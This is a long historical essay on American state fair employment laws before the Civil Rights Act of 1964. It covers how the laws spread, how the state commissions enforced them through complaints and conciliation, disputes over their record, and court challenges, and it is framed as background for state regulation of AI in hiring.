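# State fair employment laws before 1964 and what they suggest for state AI regulation

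## How the states came to act before Congress, 1941 to 1964

Between 1945 and 1964, about half of the American states made it illegal for private employers to discriminate by race, creed, colour or national origin. Congress passed no such law until the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The state statutes, known at the time as fair employment laws, are of interest again because states have begun to regulate artificial intelligence, including its use in hiring, while Congress has not agreed on a law. Many workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, as Burrows (2026) points out in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. What, if anything, the fair employment laws suggest for state AI regulation depends on what they did, whom they reached and what became of them after the federal law arrived.

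### Preemption and patchworks

*Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. For example, a federal statute has barred states from regulating airline fares since 1978, so a state cap on ticket prices would be void.

Preemption can leave states some room to regulate or none. Under *floor preemption*, Congress sets a minimum that overrides weaker state rules but not stronger ones. The minimum wage works this way, since a state may make employers pay more than the federal rate but cannot let them pay less. Under *ceiling preemption*, a state may not require more than federal law does. For example, no state can require a stronger health warning on cigarette packets than the one Congress prescribes.

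A *patchwork* is a set of rules on one subject that differ from state to state or exist only in some states. For example, a driver holding a phone may break the law by crossing a state line.

Before 1964 no federal statute banned race discrimination in private hiring, so the states faced no federal preemption on the subject. Each state could choose whether to act, and protection varied from state to state, with no federal minimum.

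### The wartime committee and the bills that failed

The federal government acted before the states, but only by presidential order and only for the length of the war. In 1941 A. Philip Randolph, who led the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, a Black railway union, threatened a mass march on Washington unless President Roosevelt opened defence jobs to Black workers. Roosevelt gave way, and on 25 June he signed Executive Order 8802, which banned discrimination in the war industries and set up a Fair Employment Practices Committee to receive and investigate complaints. *The Passage of State Fair Employment Legislation, 1945-1964* (Chen 2001) attributes his decision to the embarrassment of a march while Congress was debating preparedness, largely unfounded fears of rioting, and a better-founded worry that racial conflict would slow production.

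Roosevelt could issue the executive order without a vote in Congress, but the committee, which had no statute behind it, still needed money. The Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *Fair Employment Practices Legislation and Proposals* (1946), a survey for the territorial legislature, traces the committee's funding. The money came first from the President's emergency war funds. In 1944 Congress gave the committee $500,000 a year. In 1945 Congress left it out of the appropriation for war agencies, and by 1946 it no longer existed. Southern congressmen had harassed it throughout, and Roosevelt had already had to reconstitute it once, in 1943.

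Supporters of the wartime Fair Employment Practice Committee tried to replace it with a permanent commission. In the Congress of 1943–44, the labour committees of both chambers approved bills to create one, but neither bill reached the floor. In the next Congress, Senator Dennis Chavez of New Mexico introduced a bill that would have let a federal commission hear complaints, order an employer to hire or reinstate a worker with back pay, and ask a court of appeals to enforce the order. Firms that broke the law would have lost their government contracts. The bill reached the Senate floor, where opponents filibustered it, prolonging debate to prevent a vote. A coalition of Southern Democrats and conservative Republicans stopped this bill and its successors.

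The Hawaii researchers found that hardly anyone defended discrimination in the congressional debate. Both sides called it unjust and a danger to democracy, but they disagreed about the remedy. Supporters wanted an agency that could punish it. Opponents argued that the practices were too deeply rooted, that a sudden attempt to end them would make things worse, and that only gradual education could change people's attitudes. State laws later divided over the same question, with some including enforcement powers and others not.

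### New York's law of 1945

Thirteen states had anti-discrimination laws of some kind before 1945, most of them narrow. New York had the most, but its laws did not cover ordinary private employers. They banned discrimination in admission to the practice of law in 1909, in employment by utility companies in 1933, in public works contracts in 1935, in union membership in 1940, and in defence work in 1941.

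A temporary state commission had looked at that gap in 1938. It found that Black workers in New York were largely shut out of banks, insurance companies, utilities and much factory work, and it blamed employers' indifference more than personal prejudice. But it doubted that a legislature could do much about private hiring. Carle (2011), in *A Social Movement History of Title VII Disparate Impact Analysis*, sees this doubt as left over from the decades when the Supreme Court struck down labour laws for interfering with freedom of contract. The Court had stopped doing so by the late 1930s, and the war then provided both a grievance and a precedent for legislation. Harlem legislators pushed for a ban on discrimination by defence contractors, the governor set up a committee to handle complaints of job bias, and a second state commission held public hearings and drafted a general bill.

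Three organisations led the campaign for the bill. The National Urban League had spent decades persuading employers to take on Black workers, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) preferred lawsuits and public protest, and the American Jewish Congress cared about the bill because it covered religion as well as race. Puerto Rican, Italian, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish groups joined, as did the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), the newer and less segregated of the two union federations. The American Federation of Labor (AFL) also supported the bill, but with visibly less enthusiasm.

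Business opponents predicted that companies would be blackmailed through groundless complaints and harassing investigations, that white employees would resent new colleagues, and that industry would leave the state. Others argued that the bill would worsen discrimination and lead to hiring by quota. The quota objection has lasted the longest. The bill told employers to ignore race, but opponents presumably reasoned that an employer who feared complaints could protect himself by hiring a safe number from each group, which would require him to keep count by race.

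Irving Ives, the Republican majority leader, and Elmer Quinn, the Democratic minority leader, sponsored New York's Ives-Quinn bill. It passed the Assembly by 109 votes to 32 and the Senate by 49 to 6, and Governor Thomas Dewey, a Republican, signed it on 12 March 1945. In 1949–50 New York sent a Freedom Train of historic documents around the state. According to the New York State Archives' *New York State Antidiscrimination Law* (1945), the volume that accompanied the train presented the act as the country's first general law against job discrimination.

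The Act declared the chance to get work without discrimination a civil right. An employer could not refuse to hire someone, dismiss them, or give them worse pay or terms because of race, creed, colour or national origin. A union could not exclude or expel a worker on those grounds. Employers and employment agencies could not use job advertisements, application forms or questions to applicants that expressed a racial or religious preference, unless the job truly required it. The Act protected people who complained or testified. It also made it unlawful for anyone, including fellow employees, to pressure an employer into discriminating, so employers could no longer use their workers' objections as an excuse.

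The Act did not cover non-profit organisations or employers with fewer than six workers. A new State Commission Against Discrimination, with five members on salaries of $10,000 a year, enforced it. The commission first had to attempt conciliation, meaning private negotiation with the employer. If that failed, it could hold a hearing and issue a cease-and-desist order, which the courts would enforce. Anyone who defied the commission risked a fine of up to $500, a year in prison, or both. Workers could not take their own cases to court. Engstrom (2011) stresses in *The Lost Origins of Fair Employment Law* that civil rights groups of the 1940s championed laws that gave an administrative agency the exclusive power to enforce them, and that the states adopted this approach.

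### How the laws spread

New Jersey passed its law a month after New York. Other states copied the New York text in bursts separated by long gaps. Chen dates the enforceable laws as follows.

| Year | States passing an enforceable fair employment law |
|---|---|
| 1945 | New York, New Jersey |
| 1946 | Massachusetts |
| 1947 | Connecticut |
| 1949 | New Mexico, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington |
| 1953 | Alaska (still a territory) |
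| 1955 | Michigan, Minnesota, Pennsylvania |
| 1957 | Colorado, Wisconsin |
| 1959 | California, Ohio |
| 1960 | Delaware |
| 1961 | Idaho, Illinois, Kansas, Missouri |
| 1963 | Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Vermont |
| 1964 | Hawaii |

Nevada, West Virginia and Oklahoma had laws that relied on persuasion alone, which brings the total from 26 states to 29. Of the 21 states without a fair employment law, eleven had belonged to the Confederacy. The rest included the border states of Kentucky and Maryland and thinly populated states such as Wyoming, Maine and the Dakotas.

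The enforceable state laws varied considerably. *Employment Discrimination* (Bryenton, 1965) grouped them by how they were enforced. Most followed New York's, with an agency that could hold hearings and issue orders. Idaho, Iowa and Vermont had no such agency and made discrimination an offence, which left enforcement to the courts. Nebraska's statute covered only labour unions and firms making military supplies. Excluding those four leaves 22 states with systems similar to New York's, which is why counts of the fair employment states in the literature range from the low to the high twenties.

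The same argument that had split Congress led some states to pass laws their agencies could not enforce. In 1945 Indiana told its labour department to study discrimination and look for ways to end it, but gave it no power over employers who discriminated. That year Wisconsin let its Industrial Commission investigate complaints, hold hearings, advise the parties and publish its findings. Both legislatures later decided that this was too little and gave their agencies the power to issue orders, Wisconsin in 1957 and Indiana in 1963. These reversals are some evidence against the milder method, since both states had tried it for more than a decade.

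No Southern state passed a fair employment law before Congress acted in 1964. Collins (2003), in *The Labor Market Impact of State-Level Anti-Discrimination Laws, 1940–1960*, calculated that by then 98 percent of Black Americans outside the South lived in states with such laws, compared with 40 percent of Black Americans nationwide (Bryenton gives 41 percent). These percentages imply that about six in ten Black Americans lived in the South, where no state law protected them.

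Living in a state with a law also did not guarantee its protection. The minimum employer size for coverage ranged from four employees in some states to a hundred in Illinois, and most statutes exempted charities, clubs and religious bodies. New York's Act protected few maids in private households, because few households employed six people. The 98 percent is therefore an upper limit on coverage, and the true figure is probably well below it.

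### One employer, three states

To see the differences, suppose that in 1955 a manufacturer has plants in Buffalo, New York; Racine, Wisconsin; and Atlanta, Georgia. A qualified Black machinist applies at each plant, and each time the foreman says the company does not hire Black machinists.

In Buffalo, the machinist can complain to the state commission. If an investigation supports the complaint, the commission must try to settle the matter quietly with the company. If the company refuses, the commission can hold a hearing and order it to hire the machinist with back pay. The company may appeal to the state courts. If it loses and still does not comply, its managers face the fine and the prison term.

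In Racine the machinist can go to the Industrial Commission, which may investigate, hold a hearing, tell the company that it ought to behave differently, and make its opinion public. There the matter ends. A company that minds its reputation may give in, and one that does not can throw the letter away. (Had the plant stood in Milwaukee, a city ordinance of 1946 would have added a $10 fine or five days in jail.)

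Workers in Atlanta had no state agency to complain to. They could complain to the federal government, but only about firms with government contracts. Presidents Truman and Eisenhower had kept a limited version of the wartime rule for these firms, and from 1953 a committee under the Vice-President passed complaints to the federal agency that held the contract and told it to investigate. A machinist could therefore complain about being rejected by an aircraft plant with a government contract, but not by a furniture factory without one.

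The state laws the company faced differed in strength more than they conflicted. Wisconsin only encouraged employers to do what New York required, and Georgia had no fair employment law. By following New York's rule everywhere, the company would have satisfied every state's fair employment law. It could also lawfully have run an integrated line in Buffalo and an all-white one in Atlanta, or built its next plant in Georgia, much as New York's business lobby had warned.

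### Why some states went first

The scholars William Collins and Anthony Chen have tried to explain the order in which states adopted these laws. Working independently, both used event-history analysis, a family of statistical methods for studying how long something takes to happen. The method is useful because it also draws evidence from states that never passed a law, which a simpler comparison of adoption dates would have to leave out.

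In *The Political Economy of Race and the Adoption of Fair Employment Laws*, Collins (2001) modelled how long each state waited to act, based on the state's characteristics. The non-Southern states that moved early tended to have larger shares of union members, Jews, Catholics and NAACP members. He also found some evidence that states acted sooner where the parties competed closely and where neighbouring states had already acted. An earlier version, *The Political Economy of Race, 1940-1964* (Collins 2000), found weaker evidence that Republican dominance delayed action.

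Chen split time into separate years. His data have one entry for each non-Southern state in each year from 1941 to 1964 in which its legislature met, 516 entries in all, and a state drops out once it has passed an enforceable law. With Alaska and Hawaii left out, 24 laws remain. The model estimates $P_{it}$, the probability that state $i$ passes a law in year $t$ if it has not done so already:

$$\log\frac{P_{it}}{1-P_{it}} = a + b_1 x_i + b_2 z_{it}$$

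Here $x_i$ stands for traits that Chen treats as fixed, such as the Catholic share of the population, and $z_{it}$ for traits that change from year to year, such as income or the governor's party. Chen added the second group, since Collins had measured every trait at a single point in time. To show the size of each effect, Chen imagines a state with a 20 percent chance of passing a law in a given year and raises one trait by a standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between states. Higher income per head raises the chance to 46 percent, and closer party competition raises it to 42 percent. A larger Black share of the population lowers it to about 5 percent.

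Party control had the most consistent effect. Chen found that a state was most likely to pass a law when Democrats held the governorship and both houses. In a 2007 article, whose abstract appears in the Legal History Blog's *Chen on State Fair Employment Practices Legislation, 1945-1964* (2008), Chen argued that a law was substantially less likely where Republicans held a veto point, a place in the legislative process where one group can stop a bill. Chen attributes this to an alliance between Republican office-holders and organised business.

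Pennsylvania shows how a party holding a veto point could delay a fair employment law. Supporters introduced a bill in every session from 1945, and the Republican majority kept blocking it. In 1955 liberal Republicans from the cities began to fear that this would hurt them in Philadelphia's mayoral election. Party leaders let the bill out of a Senate committee, knowing that it would probably pass on the floor, and it became law that year.

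But New York passed its law under a Republican governor and a Republican majority leader, and in Massachusetts ten of the 22 Republican senators joined the Democrats to pass theirs. Of Chen's 24 laws, 16 came from states that Democrats did not fully control. This is still consistent with his finding, because Republicans governed so much of the North. Democrats held full control in only about a fifth of the state-years in his data but produced a third of the laws, roughly double the rate of everyone else. That difference is real, though far smaller than the one his model gives after adjusting for wealth, competition and other factors. The direction of the party effect therefore looks solid, but its size depends on the adjustments.

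Collins and Chen agree that states with close party competition tended to pass these laws sooner. Chen argues that Black voters, who overwhelmingly wanted the laws, could swing a close election, so both parties had reason to court them. Collins and Chen also agree that a large Black population did not bring a law sooner. Chen suspects that white workers in states with large Black populations saw Black workers as rivals for jobs and resisted. He may well be right, but his data don't measure white opinion.

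Chen and Collins disagree about the influence of the groups that campaigned. Chen found no statistically significant effect for Jews, Catholics, industrial unions or NAACP membership, and he presents this as a contradiction of Collins. The contradiction is weak, because Chen's model estimates twenty effects from 24 laws, which leaves little power to detect modest effects, and his estimates for Jews, Catholics and industrial unions point the same way as Collins's. They also measured unions differently. Chen compared the membership of industrial unions with that of craft unions, while Collins measured CIO members as a share of the whole population. Chen did not test for the influence of neighbouring states, so the evidence on that point comes from Collins alone.

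A third study, Bahr's *The enactment of anti-discrimination policy in the United States, 1937–1967*, covers all 48 contiguous states and includes fair housing laws as well as fair employment laws. Bahr argues that protest and party politics both mattered, and found that reform was most likely where organised pressure coincided with favourable political conditions. New York had both in 1945, when a broad coalition outside the legislature backed the bill and leaders of both parties sponsored it.

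The South had neither. Chen left the former Confederate states out of his model. Collins estimated his model on the rest of the country, then used it to predict when the Southern states would have passed their own fair employment laws. He took the predicted dates as a measure of how much those states' workers depended on Congress.

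## How the state commissions enforced the law, and with what means

In most states a commission could not open a formal case until a rejected worker complained. *Civil Rights Policy in the Federal System* (Witherspoon 1965) traces this method to the wartime Fair Employment Practices Committee, which the first state commissions took as their model. The states also gave their commissions powers that the committee had lacked, allowing them to summon witnesses and, if negotiation failed, issue binding cease-and-desist orders.

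### One complaint in New York

The Black machinist whom the foreman in Buffalo turned away files a sworn complaint with the State Commission Against Discrimination, which assigns the case to one of its members. A staff investigator collects the facts through interviews, letters, phone calls and a check of the company's records. Some investigations took forty or more such steps. The investigator also explains the law to the company, because the commissions attributed much discrimination to misinformation. The case can end here if the company offers a remedy, and many commissions settled most of their cases this way.

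Otherwise the commissioner decides whether there is probable cause, meaning enough evidence to credit the complaint. He dismisses the complaint if there is not, and otherwise tries conciliation, privately asking the company to remedy what it did to the machinist and, if its general practice is at fault, to change how it hires. If a manager expects trouble on the shop floor, the commissioner tells him about other firms in the same trade that took on Black workers without any. The tone is friendly, but Meiners (1957), in *Fair Employment Practices Legislation*, thought that conciliation would fail without the threat of compulsion, because many employers who seemed willing to be persuaded knew that the commission could compel them.

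If the company still refuses, the commission holds a hearing. Its staff present the case, and the commission's adjudicating branch decides it. Witherspoon's model statute for new commissions would have barred the commissioner who investigated a complaint from judging it. A company that loses can appeal, and the commission can ask the state courts for an injunction to enforce its order. Few cases reached the courts, though in 1954 New York's highest court upheld the state's commission in a case of religious discrimination.

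The Act set a fine and a prison term for defying the commission, but no penalty for discrimination itself. A company could exclude Black machinists for years, then agree in conciliation to stop, and pay no fine.

### What became of the complaints

New York's commission issued hardly any orders. In 1946, its first full year, it received 752 complaints, including 442 from Black workers, 118 from Jews and 32 from people of Italian descent. It settled 290 in conference. Another 277 ended because the complainant withdrew, the commission rejected the complaint or the law did not cover it, and 185 remained open. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's summary of the commission's report to Governor Dewey, the commission took no punitive action in any case.

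The counts for the following years are much lower. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *N Y Law on Racial and Religious Equality in Business Working Well* gives 273 sworn complaints for 1948. Meiners gives 317 for 1954, or about one for every 50,000 New Yorkers, and fewer than 3,000 in total for the first nine years. The commission had expected a flood of complaints, and Meiners suspects that legislatures had exempted small employers because they feared one.

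The drop after 1946 may partly reflect a change in how the commission counted complaints. In 1957 the commission announced that it had received 502 complaints in six months, more than in any earlier full year except 1956, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Bias Complaints Up in New York State for First Half of Year*. That conflicts with the 752 complaints reported for 1946 unless the two figures were counted differently. The 1946 figure probably includes informal complaints, which the commission later counted separately. Complaints did rise modestly in the late 1950s, but the increase included complaints about housing and public places. In 1962 the commission received 611 complaints about jobs.

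Most complaints failed. New York's commission found an unlawful practice in 203 of the 710 job complaints it closed in 1960, about 29 percent, and in 24 percent of those it closed in 1962. Pennsylvania's commission found probable cause more often, in 565 of the 1,307 complaints it handled between 1956 and 1963, or 43 percent. It settled all but one of the 565 by conciliation. It dismissed another 44 percent of all complaints because the evidence did not support them. The rest fell outside its jurisdiction, or the complainant dropped them.

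New York held four formal hearings in its first ten years. Meiners cites a study of about 6,000 cases before ten state commissions, of which seven reached a hearing and two went on to the courts. The fair employment laws had copied the procedure of the labour relations boards, which rule on disputes between unions and employers, but the boards held hearings far more often. Robison (1964), in *Comment*, put the share of their cases that reached a formal hearing at about 10 percent. At that rate the ten commissions would have held some 600 hearings. Robison, who worked for the American Jewish Congress, explained the difference by the unions' stake in the outcome. A union's place in the plant depends on winning its case, so unions press the boards for quick rulings. Civil rights organisations sympathised with the commissions' aims, but their survival did not depend on any one case.

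### Staff, money and caseloads

The commissions' budgets and staff sizes varied widely. The budgets in the table come from Witherspoon, and the staff numbers come from *Hindsight and Foresight about FEPC* (Feild 1964), an assessment by an official of the US Conference of Mayors. The rates per resident use the 1960 census, and a dash means that Witherspoon, Feild and Meiners give no figure.

| State | Budget | Cents per resident | Staff | Job complaints | Formal hearings |
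|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $1,537,000 (1963) | 9.2 | About 175 | 611 in 1962 (3.6 per 100,000 residents) | 4 in the first ten years |
| Pennsylvania | $655,878 (1964) | 5.8 | – | About 220 a year by 1964 (1.9 per 100,000) | At most 1, 1956–63 |
| Oregon | $100,000 (1963) | 5.7 | – | – | 1, 1949–52 |
| Michigan | $390,000 (1960) | 5.0 | 10 professionals | – | – |
| Ohio | $205,000 (1965) | 2.1 | – | 930 in 1963 (9.6 per 100,000) | – |
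| California | $203,000 (1960) | 1.3 | Under 35 | – | – |
| Illinois | $34,250 (1962) | 0.3 | 5 | – | – |

These budgets often paid for more than enforcing the fair employment law, because many states had also made their commissions responsible for fighting discrimination in housing, hotels and restaurants. New York's commission spent about 70 percent of its budget on employment discrimination. Michigan's budget seems too large for its small professional staff, so the two figures may come from different years.

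The sixteen state commission budgets that Witherspoon lists total about $3.7 million a year, nearly three-fifths of it in New York and Pennsylvania. Some cities spent more than their states. In 1964 Chicago gave $376,553 to a commission that operated mainly without enforcement powers, eleven times what Illinois had spent two years earlier on a state agency that had those powers. New Jersey's Division Against Discrimination, part of the state's education department, had two vacant seats on its commission in 1955, according to its report *Ten Years of Progress in Civil Rights*.

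Feild called most of the commissions' budgets "pitifully inadequate" and thought the shortage of money had done more damage than any other factor. Michigan's ten professionals were responsible for 38,000 employers. If each had reviewed two employers a week, covering them all once would have taken more than thirty years. Feild exempted only New York from this criticism. Its commission employed more people than the whole federal programme for government contractors, which covered about 300,000 workplaces and nearly 20 million workers.

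Funding does not explain how few people complained, however. Ohio received more than twice as many job complaints per resident as New York on less than a quarter of the budget per resident. New York spent roughly $1,800 on employment work for each job complaint it received, and Ohio spent no more than about $220. Part of the gap comes from New York's spending on work other than complaints, such as educational campaigns and investigations it started itself. Ohio's law was also only four years old. But New York's commission, the best funded in the country, still had to close fewer than three job complaints a day.

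### Why so few people complained

Workers could complain only about jobs they had applied for. Witherspoon observed that Black job seekers mostly applied to firms that already employed Black workers, because they did not want to waste a day on a certain refusal. The firms that discriminated most therefore attracted the fewest Black applicants and the fewest complaints. A commission that relied on complaints to decide which firms to investigate would tend to miss them.

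Many workers did not know that the commissions existed, and Witherspoon lists this among the main reasons for the shortage of complaints. New York's commission tried to reach workers with films, which, according to Meiners, it showed 3,087 times in 1949 to about 513,000 people. Yet complaints stayed at around 250 to 350 a year. This suggests that publicity alone was not enough, though it does not refute Witherspoon, because the audiences may have included few of the people whom employers were turning away. Distance may have mattered too. In 1962 the commission attributed a rise in complaints around New York City to the branch offices it had opened there.

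According to Meiners, other workers did not file complaints because they feared legal proceedings or reprisal, or because they were used to putting up with discrimination that seemed normal. Many of the laws banned retaliation against complainants, but a worker who relied on that ban had to file a second complaint with the same commission.

Delay was probably the most avoidable problem. Robison thought that the first week after filing was critical, and that a worker who complained on a Monday should know by Friday how the employer had answered. Too often, weeks went by without news. He contrasted this with the New York City housing commission, which contacted the landlord within two or three days. He thought the state commissions could have moved faster without much difficulty, since in perhaps 80 or 90 percent of the cases with merit the employer was obviously in the wrong and would settle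 quickly if the commission seemed serious. Since unemployed workers can't wait months for a ruling, many complainants must have found other work by the time a commission secured an offer.

Those who waited also had poor prospects. In New York, more than 70 percent of complainants did not get a finding in their favour, and they could not sue the employer instead. Witherspoon found that minority workers and civil rights groups had little confidence of getting a prompt and effective remedy.

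### Complaints that private groups organised

The groups that had campaigned for New York's law tried to make up the shortage themselves. In 1946 the American Jewish Congress helped survey employment agencies that specialised in office jobs, and found that only about a quarter were complying with the law. Marian Wynn Perry, an NAACP lawyer, led press campaigns and brought enforcement actions where she thought the commission was doing too little. By 1949 a committee at the Harlem Urban League's headquarters had a paid secretary who recorded cases of discrimination and helped people file complaints.

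The most ambitious plan came in January 1948 from the NAACP, the Urban League of Greater New York and the American Jewish Congress, in an announcement Carle found in the NAACP's papers. The three groups wanted to hire a full-time professional to "stimulate the filing" of complaints, with test cases aimed at large employers, important industries and unsettled points of law. They also planned to send minority applicants to employers in large numbers. An employer who rejects one Black applicant can usually find some fault with him, but excuses for rejecting fifty qualified Black applicants are hard to believe.

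New York's commission interpreted "aggrieved person" broadly enough to let an organisation file a complaint, and Rhode Island's law expressly allowed it. Private groups mattered outside New York too, since most complaints came from people who had spoken to someone at a commission or a private civil rights agency.

Groups like the NAACP could supply complaints, but the commission decided what to do with them. The NAACP sent New York's commission complaints about General Motors, which had no Black foremen or office workers. The commission investigated, said it was disappointed in so prominent a company, and recommended that General Motors recruit more widely for its office jobs. The NAACP had no way to turn that recommendation into an order. Its secretary, Walter White, had already accused the commission in 1946 of long delays and of spending too much time on pamphlets and press releases.

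### Investigations without a complaint

New York's commission could also investigate an employer on its own initiative. It started 44 investigations in 1951, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Bias in Employment Reduced in New York, Commission Reports* (1952), and 114 into employment in 1960. That year it found unlawful discrimination in 78 percent of the cases it had started itself, compared with about 29 percent of those that began with a complaint.

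The 78 percent figure suggests that the commissioners found discrimination more effectively by choosing where to look than by relying on complaints. It isn't an estimate of the share of New York's employers that discriminated, because the commission chose which ones to investigate. The result fits Witherspoon's point about where Black workers applied, since an investigator could visit a bank even if no Black clerk had applied there.

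The commission did not build on this success, partly because of a gap in the law. When it started a case itself, it could investigate and persuade, but it could not issue an enforceable order unless a worker complained. The commission asked the legislature to close this gap but later stopped asking. In nineteen years, it reached agreements with about 2,000 employers to revise their general hiring practices. All of these employers had previously faced a complaint.

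Some other states let the commission itself file a formal complaint, and some gave that power to an official such as the attorney general, so a case could lead to an order without any victim coming forward. Feild judged that commissions without this power and sanctions to back it had been less effective. He pointed to the federal contractor programme under President Kennedy's 1961 executive order, in which agencies reviewed companies without waiting for complaints and required them to take steps to widen opportunity. Congress adopted part of the idea in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which let a member of the new federal commission file a complaint.

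### The dispute over the record

Elmer Carter, a member and later chair of New York's commission, had edited the Urban League's magazine and brought the League's faith in persuading employers to the job. In 1954 he wrote that companies that had never employed Black workers had hired some within a very short time. He thought the Act had helped managers who already wanted to change, because they could now tell reluctant colleagues that the law required it. Irving Ives, the law's Republican sponsor, had warned in 1945 that frequent penalties would signal a fundamental problem that the law could not correct.

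Bryenton quotes a 1958 survey of twelve state commissions, which the commissions' own staffs answered. It reported that the commissions' work was bringing down one major barrier after another and that minority workers had gained new confidence.

Herbert Hill of the NAACP argued in *Twenty Years of State Fair Employment Practice Commissions* (1964) that the state laws had failed because the states had never used the laws' potential. His main evidence was that the position of Black workers in the northern states had not changed in any basic way for twenty years and was getting worse. Sutin (1965), in *The Experience of State Fair Employment Commissions*, asked whether weak statutes, inertia, political debts and timidity had left the agencies unfit for the role that Congress had just given them. Witherspoon blamed the design of the commissions, above all their reliance on individual complaints,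 and reported that Black communities in the North had begun to bypass them.

The evidence supports Carter on one point, that persuasion worked much better with a law behind it. Kansas set up a commission in 1953 that could only educate and conciliate, and business owners ignored it for years. In 1961 it convinced the legislature to give it enforcement powers, and business owners then cooperated. Baltimore's city commission met similar resistance before 1961, when some employers refused to attend its hearings or obey its orders. In the year after it gained enforcement powers, complaints doubled and no employer refused to cooperate. Some settled as soon as they learned that a worker had complained. Both accounts come from the commissions, but they describe specific events, such as refusals to attend a hearing, which are harder to exaggerate than general progress.

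Pennsylvania's 564 settlements out of 565 are weaker evidence, because a commission could reach that rate by being formidable or by asking for very little, and the commission itself decided which settlements were satisfactory. New York's commission studied what happened after its settlements and found that 85 percent of the employers involved had substantially increased the number of Black workers in skilled and semi-skilled jobs. That favours Carter, although this commission was also judging its own work, and wartime and postwar demand for labour was drawing Black workers into better jobs anyway.

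The charge of underfunding fits Illinois, California and Michigan, but not New York, which had the staff to do more. The charge of timidity therefore carries most weight in New York. The commission there chose to hold four hearings in ten years and was proud of its restraint, advertising in its first decade that it had never forced an employer to comply. Feild was more sympathetic to the agencies than Hill was. He accepted that caution had made sense while the laws were new and open to legal challenge, but still thought that enforcement "could and should have been more decisive".

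Hill and Carter also measured different things. Carter looked at the firms his commission had dealt with, while Hill looked at all Black workers in the North, whose prospects also depended on schooling, migration and the decline of factory jobs. The commission could have transformed every firm it dealt with and still left Hill's figures almost unchanged. Michigan's law covered 38,000 employers. New York had twice Michigan's population and its law reached smaller firms, so its 2,000 agreements covered something like one employer in forty.

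Robison took a position between them. He rejected the view that the laws had failed, though he admitted he was relying on observation and guesswork, and he thought the commissions' caution had done more harm than good. Defenders of that caution credited it with the general acceptance of the laws by 1964, but Robison suspected that white workers had accepted the laws because little had changed. He thought tougher enforcement between 1945 and 1950 would have met resistance that the states could have managed, and would have set a different pattern for later laws.

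## How employers and unions responded, in court and in hiring

Organised business opposed fair employment laws in state after state. *Survey Shows Business Groups Oppose F.E.P.C. Laws*, from the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), summarises a study of campaigns in 27 states. The study identified a business organisation leading the opposition wherever the issue came into the open. When New York debated its bill in 1945, the state Chamber of Commerce suggested removing the penalties, according to JTA's *Labor and Legislative Leaders Demand Immediate Passage of N.Y. Anti-Discrimination Bill*. Supporters answered that the law would mean nothing without penalties.

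Employers had predicted baseless complaints, hiring by quota, resentful white staff and an exodus of industry. Davis (1952), in *A Look At FEPC*, checked some of these fears for a North Carolina newspaper whose readers mostly disliked the idea of such a law. The eleven states that then had laws, some of them voluntary, had handled about 5,000 cases in seven years. Five of those cases had reached a public hearing, and four of the five had gone to court. Davis quotes a spokesman for New York's chamber as saying the law had "confounded its opponents and surprised its friends". Executives of General Electric and Lever Brothers praised the laws in public. In February 1950 *Business Week* surveyed businessmen in places with fair employment laws and found that the laws had caused much less fuss than opponents had predicted. Some employers still saw no need for a law, but even those who had fought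 it were no longer actively hostile.

The commissions did not impose quotas. An employer could set its standards as high as it liked, provided they related to the work and applied to everyone. The commissions hesitated to force an employer to hire even one person. Meiners describes a Connecticut dairy that told a Black applicant named Draper that the job was taken, then hired a white man who applied two and a half hours later. Connecticut's commission ordered the dairy to stop refusing to employ Draper, but a court narrowed this to an order not to reject him for his race if he applied again. New York's commission would not make an employer dismiss the person hired in a complainant's place or create a new job for the complainant, because it thought the resulting bitterness would do more harm than good. Many complainants no longer wanted the job by then. In Minnesota, 52 percent of complainants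 who had been refused a job asked only that the employer change its practice.

The evidence on whether firms left states with fair employment laws is thinner. A 1949 article, *Discrimination in Employment*, compared opponents' warnings with the states' experience and concluded that the warnings had not come true. But *Business Week* surveyed businesses in places with fair employment laws, so it would have missed any firm that had left. Industry grew quickly in the South after the war, but lower wages and weaker unions drew firms there, so it is hard to tell whether fair employment laws affected where they built.

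### Could a state regulate a national organisation?

Some organisations that operated in many states argued that only Congress could tell them whom to admit or hire. The Supreme Court rejected this argument from a union in 1945 and from an airline in 1963.

The Railway Mail Association was a union of 22,000 postal clerks who worked for the federal government. Its constitution admitted only white people and Native Americans. When one of its branches tried to admit other members, the association refused them, and New York's Industrial Commissioner prepared to enforce a 1940 state law that banned racial exclusion by unions. The association sued and lost in New York's highest court, then in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Railway Mail Association v. Corsi* (1945).

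The association argued mainly that the Fourteenth Amendment protected its freedom to choose its members. Justice Reed replied that the country had adopted the amendment to stop states from perpetuating racial discrimination, so using it to strike down a ban on discrimination would distort it. He added that a union's terms bind everyone in the workplace, so excluded workers must follow rules they had no part in making.

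The association also argued that New York was interfering with the mail, which the Constitution places under Congress. Reed found that the law regulated a private organisation and did not affect the government's choice of employees or the delivery of letters. Congress could perhaps have regulated the association, but it had not clearly shown that it meant to, so the state could act.

The Court decided the case two weeks before New York's broader Ives-Quinn Act took effect. Davis and others read it as approval of fair employment laws in general. That reading was reasonable, especially given Justice Frankfurter's separate opinion, which treated the constitutional objection as hardly worth answering. But the case concerned only the older union law, and the Court did not discuss what would happen if states made conflicting rules.

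Marlon Green, a Black pilot, applied to Continental Air Lines at its Denver headquarters, and the airline turned him down. Colorado's antidiscrimination commission investigated, tried conciliation, held hearings and found that Continental had rejected him only because of his race. It ordered the airline to stop discriminating and to give Green the first opportunity to enroll in its next training course. The Colorado courts threw out the order, and Green and the commission appealed. Seventeen other states and the federal government filed briefs on their side.

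Continental relied on the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts had long held that the clause also limits the states where Congress has not acted, because some interstate business needs uniform rules. The leading case, *Hall v. DeCuir* (1878), involved a Louisiana law against racial discrimination on steamboats. Ten states bordered the Mississippi, and the Court feared that a captain would have to let Black and white passengers share a cabin on one side of a state line and separate them on the other. In 1946 the Court used similar reasoning to strike down a Virginia law that required segregated seating on interstate buses. Continental argued that an airline flying through many states needed uniform rules just as much.

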